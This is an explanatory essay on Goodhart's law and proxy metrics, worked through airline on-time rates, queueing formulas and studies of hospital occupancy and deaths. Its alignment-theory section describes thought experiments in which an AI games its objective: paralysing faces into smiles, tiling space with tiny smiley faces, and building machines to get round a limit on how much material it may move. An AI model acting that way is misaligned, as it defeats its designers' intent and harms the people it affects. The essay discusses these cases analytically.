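# What happens to proxy metrics pushed to their extremes, and how far the extreme case predicts the failure

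## What is a proxy metric, and what does it mean to push one to an extreme?

A proxy metric is a quantity that people measure because they cannot easily measure their actual goal. Schools use test marks as a proxy for learning, and a video site uses hours watched as a proxy for how happy viewers are with what they find. Organisations of every sort rely on proxies, and so does most machine learning. A proxy tends to lose its link with the goal once people use it as a target, an observation known as Goodhart's law. How far the link weakens, and whether results on the goal itself get worse, depends on the metric and on how hard people push it.

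### Why people use proxies at all

John, Caldwell and colleagues (2023) argue in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* that rewarding a goal directly is often close to impossible. In their main example, the French officials who governed Hanoi in 1902 feared bubonic plague and paid a bounty for dead rats, and later for rat tails alone. The officials could not continuously count the living rats, and even with a count they would not have known which rat catcher to pay. A perfect measure would also have to account for every consequence of anything the catchers might do, including things nobody had thought of yet. And anyone who has to rank options consistently ends up with a single scale, however many inputs go into it.

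Time and cost are further reasons to use proxies. In *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, Manheim (2020) points out that people want schooling to produce satisfied lives and informed citizens, which take decades to show, while grades arrive every term. He also credits measurement with improvements in business, medicine and public safety, so convenience is not the only reason to use proxies.

A proxy can differ greatly from its goal even before anyone pushes it. *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020) describes a study that searched medical records for predictors of stroke. Some of the best predictors were accidental injuries, benign breast lumps and colonoscopies, which make no sense as causes. The records captured strokes only through billing codes for people who had gone to a doctor, received the right tests and been diagnosed, so the model was largely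 identifying people who use a lot of healthcare.

### Watching a number and aiming at it

A manager who uses a figure to plan next month's rota is only watching it, but if she starts paying a bonus on it, the figure becomes a target and the people whose work it measures have a reason to change it. Austin (1996), in *Measuring and Managing Performance in Organizations*, distinguishes informational from motivational measurement along these lines. The social scientist Donald Campbell made a similar point about schools when he accepted that achievement tests may be valuable indicators "under conditions of normal teaching" (quoted in Ravitch, 2012, *What Is Campbell's Law?*).

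The distinction is harder to maintain in practice than in theory. In *Dysfunctional Consequences of Performance Measurements* (1956), V. F. Ridgway argued that staff are likely to read even a purely informational measure as a definition of what matters in their job. If he was right, a manager cannot keep a number harmless just by telling staff that their pay doesn't depend on it.

In deep learning, training a network means adjusting its parameters to lower a cost function, a formula that scores how badly the network is doing. Thomas and Uminsky observe that this makes the measure the target by definition.

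### Four statements of the problem

Ridgway's version is the mildest. He called measures "undoubtedly useful" but warned that their indiscriminate use "may result in side effects and reactions outweighing the benefits", in a passage that Ness Labs' *The fallacy of "what gets measured gets managed"* reproduces. Martin, an accounting professor, summarises the cases in Ridgway's paper. An employment service judged its interviewers by the number of interviews they held, so they rushed the interviews and placed very few applicants. Investigators with a quota of eight cases a month picked quick ones as the month ended and let urgent, difficult ones wait. Production managers trying to set monthly records neglected repairs. Later reviews group Ridgway's paper with earlier work by Robert Merton (1940) and Chris Argyris (1952).

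Campbell (1976), in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change*, went further and predicted damage to the work as well as to the numbers. Under his law, the more people use a quantitative social indicator for decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it and the more likely its use is to "distort and corrupt" the activity it was meant to monitor. In one of his examples, repeated in *Campbell's Law*, superiors judge a police force by the share of crimes it solves. Officers distort the statistic by leaving complaints unrecorded until they have solved them. Pressing suspects to confess to crimes they did not commit also damages the policing itself.

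People still disagree about what Campbell wanted done. Ravitch uses his law to explain why high-stakes testing promotes cheating and a narrower curriculum. The Fordham Institute's *Trust but verify* presents the same Campbell paper as support for measurement with safeguards against manipulation. Campbell's remark about normal teaching is at least consistent with Fordham's reading.

Goodhart's own claim was narrower and came from monetary policy. In the early 1970s several central banks tried to control inflation by setting targets for measures of money that had moved steadily with it. The relationships then broke down. *Goodhart's Law* (2018) reproduces an account by Goodhart, an economist who worked for many years at the Bank of England. He recalls that some weakening was to be expected after the oil shock and the property crash of 1973–74, but he was struck that the breakdowns seemed worst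 in the measures the banks had chosen as targets. At a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in 1975, he put this as a law, meaning it as a joke, a "throwaway line": "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes".

The comparison between chosen and unchosen measures gives Goodhart's remark its force, though it is weaker evidence than an experiment. The banks had picked measures with unusually steady records, which are likely to look worse later even if nobody intervenes. Goodhart's sentence also describes only a statistical relationship, not whether the targets helped or hurt the economy. A teaching dialogue from Lancaster University uses wedding rings to make the point. If a government restricts their sale to slow population growth, couples will marry and have children without them.

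Most people know Goodhart's law in the wording of the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, from 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Manheim treats this as a paraphrase of both Goodhart and Campbell, and thinks Campbell, who presented a version of his paper in Hungary in May 1974, probably got there first. Taken literally, the paraphrase is much stronger than either original. It drops Ridgway's "may", Campbell's "the more" and Goodhart's "tend to", and so implies that a measure stops being good as soon as it becomes a target. Evidence that a relationship weakens under pressure supports Goodhart and the first half of Campbell's law, but it does not show that the measure has become useless, still less that the goal has suffered.

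### Utilisation, profit margin and resolution time

Three ordinary business metrics are enough to show most of what can happen.

- **Utilisation** = busy time ÷ available time. A repair technician who works on jobs for 6 hours of an 8-hour shift has a utilisation of 75%. The goal behind it is usually to get as much useful work as possible from people or machines that cost money whether they work or not.
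- **Profit margin** = profit ÷ revenue. A firm that sells goods for $500,000 and keeps $50,000 after costs has a margin of 10%. Owners commonly read it as a sign of the firm's lasting health.
- **Resolution time** = the mean time from opening a case to closing it. If a help desk closes three cases after 2, 3 and 10 hours, its resolution time is 5 hours. The goal is that customers get their problems solved soon.

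Utilisation, margin and resolution time each have a limit. Utilisation cannot exceed 100%, and margin reaches 100% only in a firm with no costs. Resolution time improves as it falls, so its limit is zero. Pushing a metric to its extreme means driving it towards its limit. Few organisations reach that limit, so it is useful mainly as a starting point for reasoning.

### Who sets the metric and who responds

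John and colleagues collect cases from offices, markets, brains and animal mating, and describe them with the same four terms. A *regulator* has a *goal* and rewards or selects *agents* according to a *proxy*. In Hanoi, the colonial government was the regulator, the goal was fewer rats, the proxy was the number of rat tails handed in, and the agents were the people who brought them. At a help desk, the head of support is the regulator, the staff are the agents, and resolution time is the proxy. The same person can be both an agent and a regulator, as when a division head answers to the board for profit margin and also manages staff by a proxy.

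Agents need not be people or intend anything. Peahens choose mates by their plumage, which in this scheme is a proxy for the quality of the offspring. No peacock has to plan a deception; it is enough that showier males breed more, whatever made them showy. Words such as "gaming" (raising the metric by acts that do nothing for the goal) suggest a cheat, but there may not be one.

According to John and colleagues, a proxy comes under pressure to drift from its goal only if agents' scores have consequences for them and the system is complicated enough that the causes of the proxy and the causes of the goal only partly overlap. In Hanoi, where a bounty on rat tails was meant to reduce the rat population, catching a wild rat served both the proxy and the goal. Keeping food waste off the streets, for example, would have served the goal but earned no bounty. Residents also found ways to produce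 tails that did nothing for the goal. They bred rats, and catchers apparently cut off tails and let the animals go. Because tails earned money, effort shifted towards the easiest ways to produce them. When the bounty ended, the breeders released their stock and the rat population surged.

John and colleagues expect that more complicated systems offer more such shortcuts, though they say that nobody has yet rigorously tested this.

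### How the pressure grows

Optimisation pressure is how hard incentives, selection or training push the proxy. It can grow in at least three ways, only one of which resembles pressure in the everyday sense.

The familiar way to push a metric to an extreme is to tighten the target and raise the stakes. Technicians who lose nothing by missing 75% utilisation will behave differently from technicians who lose their jobs below 95%. Tightening targets can also discourage output. Thomas and Uminsky repeat a saying from Soviet industry that a wise director fulfils the plan by 105% but never by 125%. If a director produced everything he could, that figure would become next year's plan, so he held output back.

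Pressure also grows when somebody picks the best from a longer list. Suppose a firm chooses a support contractor by its score on past resolution times. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the best of 10 bidders will be on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 about 2.5, and the best of 1,000 about 3.2. The winning score becomes more extreme because the firm looked at more bidders, even though no bidder tried harder. The winner is also more likely to have benefited from something that raises scores without helping customers. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) models selection in a related way, as a cut-off. The regulator accepts only those states of the world in which the metric is at least some value *c*, and a higher *c* means stronger selection.

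Finally, the agent can get better at the task while the target and the reward stay the same. A more capable agent finds ways to score highly that a weaker one would miss, including some the regulator did not know existed. Thomas and Uminsky mention a reimplementation of AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, that learned to pass forever when the rules allowed passing. Manheim and Garrabrant think Goodhart's law is especially critical for AI because its effects depend on how much power goes into optimising the proxy.

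### The curve, and whether it turns

In the case that worries people, the proxy and the goal both rise at first as optimisation pressure increases, because the easiest way to improve the proxy is to do the job better. Once the easy improvements run out, the proxy keeps rising while the goal rises more slowly, peaks and then falls. The turning point is the level of pressure at which the goal is highest, and pushing beyond it is called overoptimisation.

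As an invented example, suppose the pressure is *x*, the proxy equals *x*, and the goal equals *x* − *x*²/20. The discrepancy is the proxy minus the goal.

| Pressure | Proxy | Goal | Discrepancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 3.75 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| 15 | 15 | 3.75 | 11.25 |
| 20 | 20 | 0 | 20 |

The turning point is at 10. Well before that, the proxy starts to overstate how well the goal is being met, and the gap grows with every step. Strathern might say that it had stopped being a good measure. But a proxy can become a worse measure long before pushing it does harm. Here, the organisation gains by pushing up to 10, so a manager who stopped at the first sign of discrepancy would stop too early.

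A metric can be a proxy even if pushing it never makes the goal fall. If the invented formula is changed so that the goal equals 10*x*/(10 + *x*), the goal keeps rising towards 10, but more and more slowly. At a pressure of 5, the original formula gives 3.75 and the new one gives 3.33. At 10 they both give 5, and at 20 the original gives 0 while the new one gives 6.67. Someone who had only seen noisy data from moderate pressure could hardly tell which formula the data followed.

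Writers differ over how often pushing a proxy metric further starts to harm the goal. In the foreword to Austin's book, the software consultants Tom DeMarco and Timothy Lister describe dysfunction as the metric going up "comfortingly" while the goal gets worse. They call this the rule rather than the exception, but offer no count to support it. Austin reports that experts disagree sharply about the value of measurement, and he tries to find the conditions under which it works. The philosophical paper *Against Proxy* also treats it as an open question when maximising a proxy leads to bad outcomes.

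John and colleagues hold that rewarding or selecting on an imperfect proxy always creates pressure toward failure, but that this pressure "does not guarantee failure". Sometimes agents cannot fake the proxy, because the goal itself produces it. Sometimes everyone's score inflates together and the ranking stays informative, as may happen with school grades. A regulator that itself faces selection also has less room to let the proxy drift. For example, a firm that rewards the wrong thing for long enough may lose its customers to one that does not. They expect lasting failures in institutions where little selection of this kind constrains the regulator.

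## How does one reason from the extreme case?

A manager often cannot tell from data collected under moderate pressure whether a proxy is close to its turning point. Extreme-case reasoning means imagining the metric at its limit, working out what would have to be true there, and then working back to ordinary values. It has six steps.

1. Write the metric as a formula, and note anything the formula does not count.
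2. Set the formula at its limit and ask what the world would have to look like.
3. List every way of reaching the limit, cheapest first, including ways that leave the work undone.
4. Ask what each of them uses up or neglects.
5. Walk back from the limit towards today's value and ask which effect begins first.
6. State a prediction that data could refute.

Most of the effort goes into the list. "Cheapest" here means cheapest for the people being measured, even though it may be very expensive for the organisation.

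### An airline that wants every flight to leave on time

Suppose an airline tells its airport managers to reach 100% on-time departures. The goal is that passengers arrive when they expected to. A flight is on time if it leaves the gate within 15 minutes of its scheduled departure, and the formula is:

on-time rate = flights that left on time ÷ flights that left

Suppose 200 flights leave on a typical day and 160 of them are on time, so the on-time rate is 80%. Cancelled flights are not counted in either the 160 or the 200.

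If an airline's on-time departure rate is 100%, no flight it counts leaves more than 15 minutes late. Storms, sick pilots and broken parts will still occur, so either the airline keeps enough spare aircraft and crew to absorb all of them, or somebody has found a way to keep late flights out of the formula.

The cheapest way, for a manager whose budget does not cover refunds, is to cancel every flight that is running late. That gives 160 ÷ 160, or 100%. If each flight carries 150 people, 6,000 passengers don't travel. Cancelling also becomes more tempting as the rate improves:

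| On-time rate before | Gain from getting one late flight away on time | Gain from cancelling it |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.50 points | 0.40 points |
| 90% | 0.50 points | 0.45 points |
| 99% | 0.50 points | 0.50 points |

Close to the limit, the formula barely distinguishes between fixing a flight and scrapping it.

A manager can also close the doors on time and leave connecting passengers behind, which is sometimes the right decision. Suppose 140 people are on board, the missing passengers are 20 minutes away, and the next flight with free seats leaves four hours after this one. If 5 people are missing, waiting delays 145 people by 20 minutes each, a total of 2,900 passenger-minutes, while leaving delays the 5 people by 240 minutes each, a total of 1,200. If 30 are missing, waiting causes 3,400 passenger-minutes of delay and leaving causes 7,200. Waiting causes less total delay when 13 or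 more passengers are missing, but leaving gives a better on-time rate in every case.

Padding the schedule takes longer to arrange, because the planners have to rewrite the timetable. They add time to each flight and gate stop so that an aircraft that arrives late can still leave on time. If a flight and the stop after it take 135 minutes together, an aircraft can make six flights in a 13.5-hour day. If 25 minutes of padding raises that to 160 minutes, it can make only five. The first few minutes of padding are probably worth having, since they absorb many small delays and give passengers a timetable they can trust. Each later minute absorbs fewer delays but takes up just as much of the aircraft's day.

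Spare aircraft, spare crews and quicker repairs help both the metric and the goal, but they cost the most, so they come last on the list.

Working back from 100%, we can guess the order in which these failures appear. Padding probably begins first, because it breaks no rule and no passenger notices it on the day. Abandoned connections come next. Cancellations come last, because they make people angry and the gain from them is largest near the limit. The airline can check this order. After the target goes up, scheduled times should lengthen while flying time stays the same, then missed connections should rise, and finally cancellations should rise among flights that were already running late. If the on-time rate climbs without any of these changes, the prediction is wrong and the managers have probably found real improvements.

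Without any data, the exercise proves that the formula allows a perfect score on a day when 6,000 people were stranded, and it shows how a manager could get that score. It cannot prove that any manager would do so, at what target, or how many passengers would suffer. Those answers have to come from the airline's records, and they can vary a great deal. For example, if the next flight leaves after one hour instead of four, waiting becomes better than leaving at 70 missing passengers instead of 13.

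### Limiting cases in mathematics and physics

Mathematicians have long reasoned this way. George Pólya, in *Mathematics and Plausible Reasoning* (1954), discusses a game in which two players take turns laying pennies flat on a rectangular table without overlapping, and whoever lays the last penny wins. A mathematician who heard the puzzle began by imagining a table so small that one penny covers it, where the first player obviously wins. On a larger table, the first player can still put a penny in the centre and then answer every move with its mirror image, so there is always room for the reply. The tiny table suggested the answer, but the proof came from extending the strategy to ordinary tables.

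Stephens and Clement (2009), in *Extreme Case Reasoning and Model Based Learning in Experts and Students*, looked for this kind of thinking in videotapes. They counted an extreme case when someone, to reason about one situation, suggested another in which some aspect was at or near its maximum or minimum, or well outside its normal range. They coded separately for "running" the case, or drawing an inference from it, because one person may propose a case and another may reason from it.

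Stephens and Clement took their expert episodes from eleven recordings of professors and advanced graduate students thinking aloud about unfamiliar problems. One problem asked whether a spring would stretch more under the same weight if its coils were twice as wide. One expert imagined shrinking the coils until the wire was practically straight and could hardly stretch, and inferred that narrower springs stretch less. Another imagined enormous coils and said that the spring would sag a lot more. Both were right about the direction of the effect, but neither extreme case gives its size. By the standard formula for a coil spring, the stretch grows with the cube of the coil's diameter, so doubling the width multiplies the stretch by eight. Stephens and Clement add that imagining the very wide spring gives the answer quickly but offers little insight into why it is true.

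The student episodes came from two secondary-school physics classes. In one class, some students believed that the Earth's rotation causes gravity. A classmate asked them to imagine taping their feet to a small ball in space and spinning it fast. The ball's gravity would be negligible, and they would feel thrown off. Nobody argued again that rotation was the main cause of gravity, though the researchers say they cannot know what changed the other students' minds. Later the teacher asked the class to compare a person at the North Pole with one at the equator, and a student who had defended the rotation theory began to argue that spin partly counteracts the Earth's pull.

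In a study of two classes, students invented eight extreme cases themselves, four in each class. In seven of them, the student also made gestures that depicted motion or force. This fits Clement's explanation that the method works because exaggerating a difference makes it easier to picture. Weld (1990) had earlier proposed that the extreme case simply supplies a second data point.

This is evidence that people can reason this way, often without prompting, but not that they usually get the right answer. The two researchers coded the classroom tapes together while still refining their definitions, had no comparison class, and describe the result as an initial "existence proof". In another case study, *Drawing physical insight from mathematics via extreme case reasoning*, Eichenlaub, Hemingway and Redish report that novices can quickly learn to use extreme cases productively.

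### The same reasoning in alignment theory

Researchers in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue what people intend, use extreme cases to criticise proposed objectives. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gave the most general version in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014). He wrote that a system that controls *n* variables, but whose objective depends on only *k* of them, "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values", and one of those may be something people care about. In the airline example, the number of stranded passengers is an unconstrained variable. The formula gives it no weight, so even the smallest gain in the on-time rate would justify stranding any number of passengers.

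Later work proved a version of this under stated conditions, but Russell claimed only that it "often" happens. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* argues that it is likely where maximising pushes the measured variables to unusual values, and that even where they only have to reach plausible values, holding one steady can be dangerous too. An airline content with an on-time rate of roughly 82% might strand nobody, but one that insisted on exactly 82% every day would give managers a reason to hold back flights that were ready to leave. *AGI is likely to be cautious* objects that extreme values are likely only if the system knows its environment perfectly. This seems only partly right, because an uncertain manager will keep a spare crew that the on-time rate may one day depend on, but uncertainty gives her no similar reason to keep free seats for stranded passengers.

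In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom uses the term *perverse instantiation* for cases where an AI satisfies the wording of its goal by means that its designers would never accept. John Danaher describes the main example in a commentary for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET). Programmers tell a superintelligent system to make people smile, and it paralyses people's facial muscles into a grin. When the programmers forbid it to interfere with the muscles, it stimulates the part of the brain that controls them. Bostrom argues that programmers miss such options because of human habits of thought, which the system may not share. This problem is particularly relevant to the listing step, since whoever writes the list has the same blind spots as whoever wrote the metric. Danaher is unsure how seriously to take the more outlandish possibilities, or what standard to apply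 to them.

*Edge instantiation* is a narrower idea, which Eliezer Yudkowsky developed from a similar proposal by Bill Hibbard. Hibbard had suggested giving AIs the goal of making humans smile, trained on pictures of smiling people. Yudkowsky replied that the result would be space filled with tiny molecular smiley faces. *Edge instantiation*, an entry on the Alignment Forum, explains that the faces would be tiny because a fixed amount of material yields the most faces when each is as small as possible. So the highest-scoring solution tends to lie at an edge of the range of options, far from the typical case the designer had in mind.

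The entry also argues that simple repairs tend to fail. An AI told to fill a cauldron floods the building, so its designers forbid it to move more than 50 kilograms of material. It builds other machines to move the material. The designers then give it the maximum score for any result that puts at least four buckets of water in the cauldron, but it keeps refilling the cauldron to raise the probability of success from 99.9% to 99.99%. The airline could have the same problem on a smaller scale. If it counts cancelled flights as late, managers may ask the planners to take doubtful flights off the timetable the evening before. The list is therefore worth remaking after every repair.

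These examples are thought experiments, and *Edge instantiation* presents the problem's resistance to patches as a hypothesis. It also describes the problem as much less severe for less advanced agents, which search fewer options. An airport manager, for example, will never consider most of what Bostrom's system might do.

Yudkowsky's *Omnipotence test for AI safety* takes the system's power to the limit instead of its score. He argues that an AI design has a bug if it would do harm when the AI suddenly knew every fact and could bring about any outcome it chose, even if nobody expects the AI to become that powerful. He compares such a design to rocket software that would crash, and blow up the engines, when four planets aligned. Even if the next alignment were a century away, NASA would conclude that the program mishandles some more general case.

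The test doesn't measure how likely the harm is, and it doesn't need to, because it is meant to keep a design's safety from depending on a guess about what the system cannot do. That standard is sensible where one failure could be a catastrophe. It is too strict for an on-time target, because almost any business metric would fail it, and the airline needs to know which of the flaws will matter at 90%.

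### Does imagining failure help people foresee it?

The closest experimental evidence on the listing step comes from the *premortem*, a planning exercise that the psychologist Gary Klein popularised. The leader tells the team that its project has failed spectacularly. Each member writes down reasons for the failure, the team pools them, and the project manager uses them to strengthen the plan.

According to *The premortem*, an online review of the evidence, a 1989 experiment by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington found that people produced about 30% more reasons for an outcome when they imagined it as certain. The researchers did not assess the quality of the reasons, so the experiment does not show that people became better at identifying the correct ones. Klein (2007), in *Performing a Project Premortem*, misdescribes the result in an often-repeated claim that imagining an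 event has already happened "increases the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%".

*The premortem* describes a 2010 experiment by Veinott and colleagues in which 178 students assessed a lockdown plan for H1N1 flu under five conditions. Imagining that the plan had failed lowered their confidence in it about twice as much as listing pros and cons, or cons alone. That helps if they were overconfident, but it doesn't show that they became better at predicting failure.

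Gallop and Bischoff (2016) did judge quality. They put 101 experienced programme managers and engineers into teams of four to six, trained each team in either brainstorming or the premortem, and gave it 45 minutes to find the risks in adding a new fuse to a torpedo. A panel of senior academics scored the risks for creativity and plausibility, and could check them against what had gone wrong because the scenario came from a real project. The premortem teams found more risks that scored well on both, and were better at identifying the unexpected problems that the original project had missed. This is the best evidence of the three that imagining failure improves foresight, though it rests on a single scenario.

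EFCOG, an American group of energy contractors, reached a similar conclusion after reviewing 39 premortems at the Savannah River nuclear site, but this was a review by practitioners, not a controlled experiment.

In all of this work, people imagined that a plan had failed. Reasoning from a metric's extreme case means imagining something slightly different, a plan that succeeds by the metric but still fails. For example, an airline could ask its managers to imagine that every flight left on time last year but passengers are leaving for a competitor, and to explain why. None of these experiments tested a prompt like that.

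A good list of reasons for failure also doesn't guarantee that anyone will act on it. *Premortems in Game Development Teams* (Roose, Lehman and Veinott, 2023) followed ten teams on a year-long project. The teams averaged 17.8 reasons for failure and 16.7 remedies. Many of the reasons concerned games that were too complex, with too many levels or branches, yet few teams scaled their designs back.

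## What happens when utilisation approaches 100%?

A repair desk at 100% utilisation has no idle time, so when a surge of customers causes a delay, the technician can never catch up. Waits should therefore start to lengthen well before the desk reaches that limit.

Utilisation is busy time ÷ available time, so it doesn't measure how long customers wait. The easiest way for a technician to raise it is to work slowly. Suppose a customer arrives every 16 minutes 40 seconds on average and a repair takes 12 minutes, so the desk is busy 72% of the time. If the technician stretches each repair to 15 minutes, utilisation rises to 90% with no extra repairs done. In the simplest model of a queue, the average wait rises from 31 minutes to 135.

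Managers can also raise utilisation by cutting capacity. *Health Care Staffing Shortages and Potential National Hospital Bed Shortage* reports that hospital occupancy (the utilisation of beds) in the United States settled 11 percentage points higher after the pandemic than before it. Hospitalisations had barely changed, and the apparent cause was a 16% fall in staffed beds.

### How long the queue gets

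The simplest model of a random queue has one server and customers who arrive independently of one another. Service times follow an exponential distribution, so most jobs are short and a few are very long. The average wait before service begins is:

mean wait = service time × ρ ÷ (1 − ρ)

Here ρ (rho) is utilisation, written as a fraction. The formula follows from two facts. First, a new customer waits for everyone already at the desk, and each of them takes one service time on average. This is true even of the person being served, because when service times are exponentially distributed, the expected time remaining doesn't depend on how long the service has already taken. Second, on average, the number of people at the desk equals the number who arrive during one customer's whole visit (Little's law).

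If service takes 15 minutes and utilisation is 90%, then wait = 0.9 × (wait + 15). A tenth of the wait is therefore 13.5 minutes, so the whole wait is 135 minutes. The wait appears on both sides because longer visits leave more people at the desk, which makes the next visit longer.

A desk that is open around the clock could do at most 96 such repairs a day.

| Utilisation | Repairs per day | Mean wait |
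|---|---|---|
| 50% | 48 | 15 minutes |
| 80% | 77 | 60 minutes |
| 90% | 86 | 135 minutes |
| 95% | 91 | 285 minutes |
| 99% | 95 | about 25 hours |

Going from 95% to 99% gains about four repairs a day and adds 20 hours to the average wait.

Third Bit's *Queue Nonlinearity*, an explainer on this model, notes that raising utilisation from 80% to 90% adds more to the queue than raising it from 0% to 80%. It recommends never aiming above 80–85% if short delays matter. That is a sensible rule of thumb, but the curve is smooth and has no threshold at 85%. At high utilisation, halving the idle time roughly doubles the wait, so the right limit depends on how much waiting customers will tolerate.

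The formula also describes a long-run average, which a very busy desk takes a long time to reach. If the desk opens with no queue, then at 90% utilisation the average wait takes on the order of four days to settle, and at 99% it takes more than a year. A manager who tries 99% for a month will see much shorter waits than the formula predicts, and may wrongly conclude there is no problem.

Green adds in *Queueing Theory and Modeling* that the wait grows without limit only if everyone joins the queue and stays in it. In practice some people give up, as patients do when they leave an emergency department without being seen, and this keeps the queue finite while the staff remain fully busy.

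### Why the prediction depends on variability

Suppose a customer arrives exactly every 15 minutes and every repair takes exactly 15 minutes. The desk is at 100% utilisation and nobody waits. But if one repair takes 20 minutes, every later customer waits five minutes.

Kingman's formula extends the simple model to other amounts of variability. It is an approximation that works best at high utilisation:

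mean wait ≈ service time × ρ ÷ (1 − ρ) × (*a*² + *s*²) ÷ 2

Here *a* is the standard deviation of the time between arrivals divided by its mean, and *s* is the same ratio for service times. Both equal 1 in the simple model, so the last part of the formula equals 1 and the waits match those in the table. If both are zero, the wait is zero at every utilisation below 100%, and the perfectly regular desk shows that it can be zero at 100% too.

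At 90% utilisation, halving both ratios cuts the average wait from 135 minutes to about 34. The desk could then run at about 97% before the average wait returned to 135 minutes. Doubling only *s* from its original value, perhaps because the desk starts to accept unusual repairs, raises the wait from 135 minutes to about 338. A manager who wants both high utilisation and short waits can therefore book appointments or send unusual repairs elsewhere. Green says that a clinic that only tests eyesight will similarly have shorter waits than an equally large and busy clinic that treats all sorts of illness.

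Some official targets are consistent with this. According to *Influence of bed occupancy and patient characteristics on bedspacing practices*, Sweden's National Board of Health and Welfare recommends 85% bed occupancy for unplanned care and 95% for planned care, where the hospital chooses when patients arrive.

### Ten desks with one line

Ten repair desks at 90% utilisation, each with its own line, all have an average wait of 135 minutes. Some technicians will be idle while customers queue for others. If the customers form a single line and go to whichever technician is free, the average wait drops to about 10 minutes. Green gives the standard formula for *n* servers who share a line:

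mean wait = chance of having to wait × service time ÷ (*n* × (1 − ρ))

For a single desk, the chance of having to wait is 90%, and the formula gives 0.9 × 15 ÷ 0.1 = 135 minutes. For ten desks, the chance is about 67%, and the result is 0.67 × 15 ÷ (10 × 0.1), or about 10 minutes. Most of the improvement comes from the ten in the denominator. When all ten technicians are busy, one finishes a job every minute and a half on average, so the line moves quickly.

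A single desk would have to run at 40% utilisation to keep the wait to 10 minutes. But sharing a line only moves the steep part of the curve closer to 100%. At about 99% utilisation, customers of the ten pooled desks would again wait 135 minutes.

This makes a single occupancy target for all hospitals hard to defend, because a large hospital can run fuller than a small one with similar delays. Green writes that American state regulators historically used such a target, treating an average occupancy of 85% as the minimum at which a hospital might need more beds. Actual occupancy in non-profit hospitals was below 70%, so people in healthcare widely believed there were too many beds. Largely because of that belief, the number of beds fell by almost a quarter in 20 years. She argues that using average occupancy to decide how many beds a hospital needs can lead to very long waits for a bed.

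### Hospital occupancy and deaths

Queueing theory predicts delays, but a hospital's goal is for its patients to recover. In *Stress on the Ward*, Kuntz, Mennicken and Scholtes (2015) tested whether patients are more likely to die when wards are full, using the records of 82,280 patients in 256 departments of 83 German hospitals. Each patient had one of six dangerous conditions, such as stroke, heart attack or pneumonia.

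Kuntz and colleagues expected occupancy to have little effect on deaths at first, because hospitals have buffers:

- **Spare beds.** Hospitals typically plan for an average occupancy of 85–90%, which leaves some room for busy days.
- **Managers' decisions.** Managers can ask for overtime, hire temporary staff or cancel planned operations. British hospitals spent 9.4% of their nursing budget on temporary staff in 2004–05.
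- **Effort and priorities.** Doctors and nurses work harder and longer, and attend to the sickest patients first.

Once a hospital has used these up, staff start to cut corners even with seriously ill patients, and stress leads them to make more mistakes. The researchers therefore predicted a flat stretch followed by a sharp rise.

For each day of a patient's first week in hospital, they recorded the highest occupancy the patient's department had reached since admission. They then fitted two straight lines to the risk of death and used the data to estimate where the lines met. The estimate was 92.5% occupancy, with a 95% confidence interval from 88.9% to 96.0%. Below that point, they found no statistically significant effect. Above it, each additional percentage point was associated with about 34 more deaths a day per 100,000 patients, compared with an average of 757 among patients who had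 experienced such crowding.

The study attributed 78 deaths to occupancy above the threshold, which is 14.4% of the 541 deaths among patients who had experienced it and 1.8% of all 4,247 deaths in the sample.

The extreme case correctly predicts the steep rise near the limit, but it doesn't predict the long flat stretch or explain why the threshold should be at 92.5% instead of 75% or 99%. The queue formula would also be a poor guide here, because the average wait at a single desk quadruples between 50% and 80% utilisation, while deaths in the German data did not detectably change over that range. Predicting the flat stretch would have required knowing about the hospitals' buffers, not just the metric.

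Deaths may also rise slightly with occupancy below the threshold. When the researchers followed patients for 14 days instead of seven, they found a statistically significant rise there, about a tenth as steep as the rise above the threshold. They trust the seven-day results more, because patients who stay longer differ in ways the records do not capture. But the confidence interval for the seven-day results also allows for a gentle slope. At the steepest slope in that interval, a 30-point rise in occupancy below the threshold would do nearly as much harm as the few points above it.

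Using up the buffers also causes harm that mortality rates don't measure. *A New Approach for Understanding International Hospital Bed Numbers* describes English hospitals that put medical patients in other specialties' beds, frequently cancel planned operations and employ large teams to speed up discharges. High occupancy harms a patient whose hip operation is cancelled, even if mortality is unchanged.

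### Healthier patients who go home early

When a ward fills up, doctors may discharge the healthiest patients early to make room. The remaining patients are sicker on average, so the death rate can rise even if the care is as good as before. Suppose 5 of 100 patients are going to die. If 20 of the healthy ones go home early, the same 5 deaths occur among 80 patients, and the hospital death rate rises from 5% to 6.25%.

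Kuntz and colleagues dealt with this in their main analysis by keeping discharged patients in the calculation until the seventh day and counting them as survivors. In the example, that again gives 5 deaths among 100 patients, so early discharge cannot create a false rise. This method may hide a real rise, however, because anyone who died at home after leaving too soon would count as a survivor.

As a check, they modelled discharge and death together, allowing for unrecorded signs of illness that affect both. To separate the two, they used two factors that should change the chance of discharge but not the chance of death. One was whether the day was a Sunday, when hospitals send fewer people home, and the other was how many other patients the department discharged that day. The results confirmed that discharge was selective, but the threshold barely moved, to 92.4%. The check assumes that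 Sundays and other patients' discharges do not themselves affect who dies, and they could not test this.

In practice, a manager cannot simply compare 92.5% with the occupancy figure on a dashboard, because the study defined capacity differently. Official bed numbers were unreliable and did not exist for individual departments, so the researchers used the largest number of patients a department had at midnight during the study. If a department with 40 official beds had 36 patients on its busiest night, it would cross the threshold at just over 33 patients, which is about 83% of its official beds.

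### Whether other hospitals have the same threshold

*The effect of time-varying capacity utilization on 14-day in-hospital mortality* (Sharma, Moffa and colleagues, 2022) covers more than 1.1 million admissions to 102 Swiss general hospitals over one year. A day counted as high-occupancy if it was among roughly the fullest 15% of that hospital's year. Each additional high-occupancy day was associated with a 2% increase in a patient's odds of dying within 14 days (confidence interval 1% to 3%). Five such days would correspond to an increase of about 10%.

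The Swiss researchers also corrected for a kind of feedback that ordinary regression handles badly. Today's crowding affects how many patients arrive and leave tomorrow, which affects both tomorrow's crowding and the risk of death. They weighted patients to make those with and without high-occupancy days more comparable. Without the weights, the estimated increase was 1%. They had no data on staffing.

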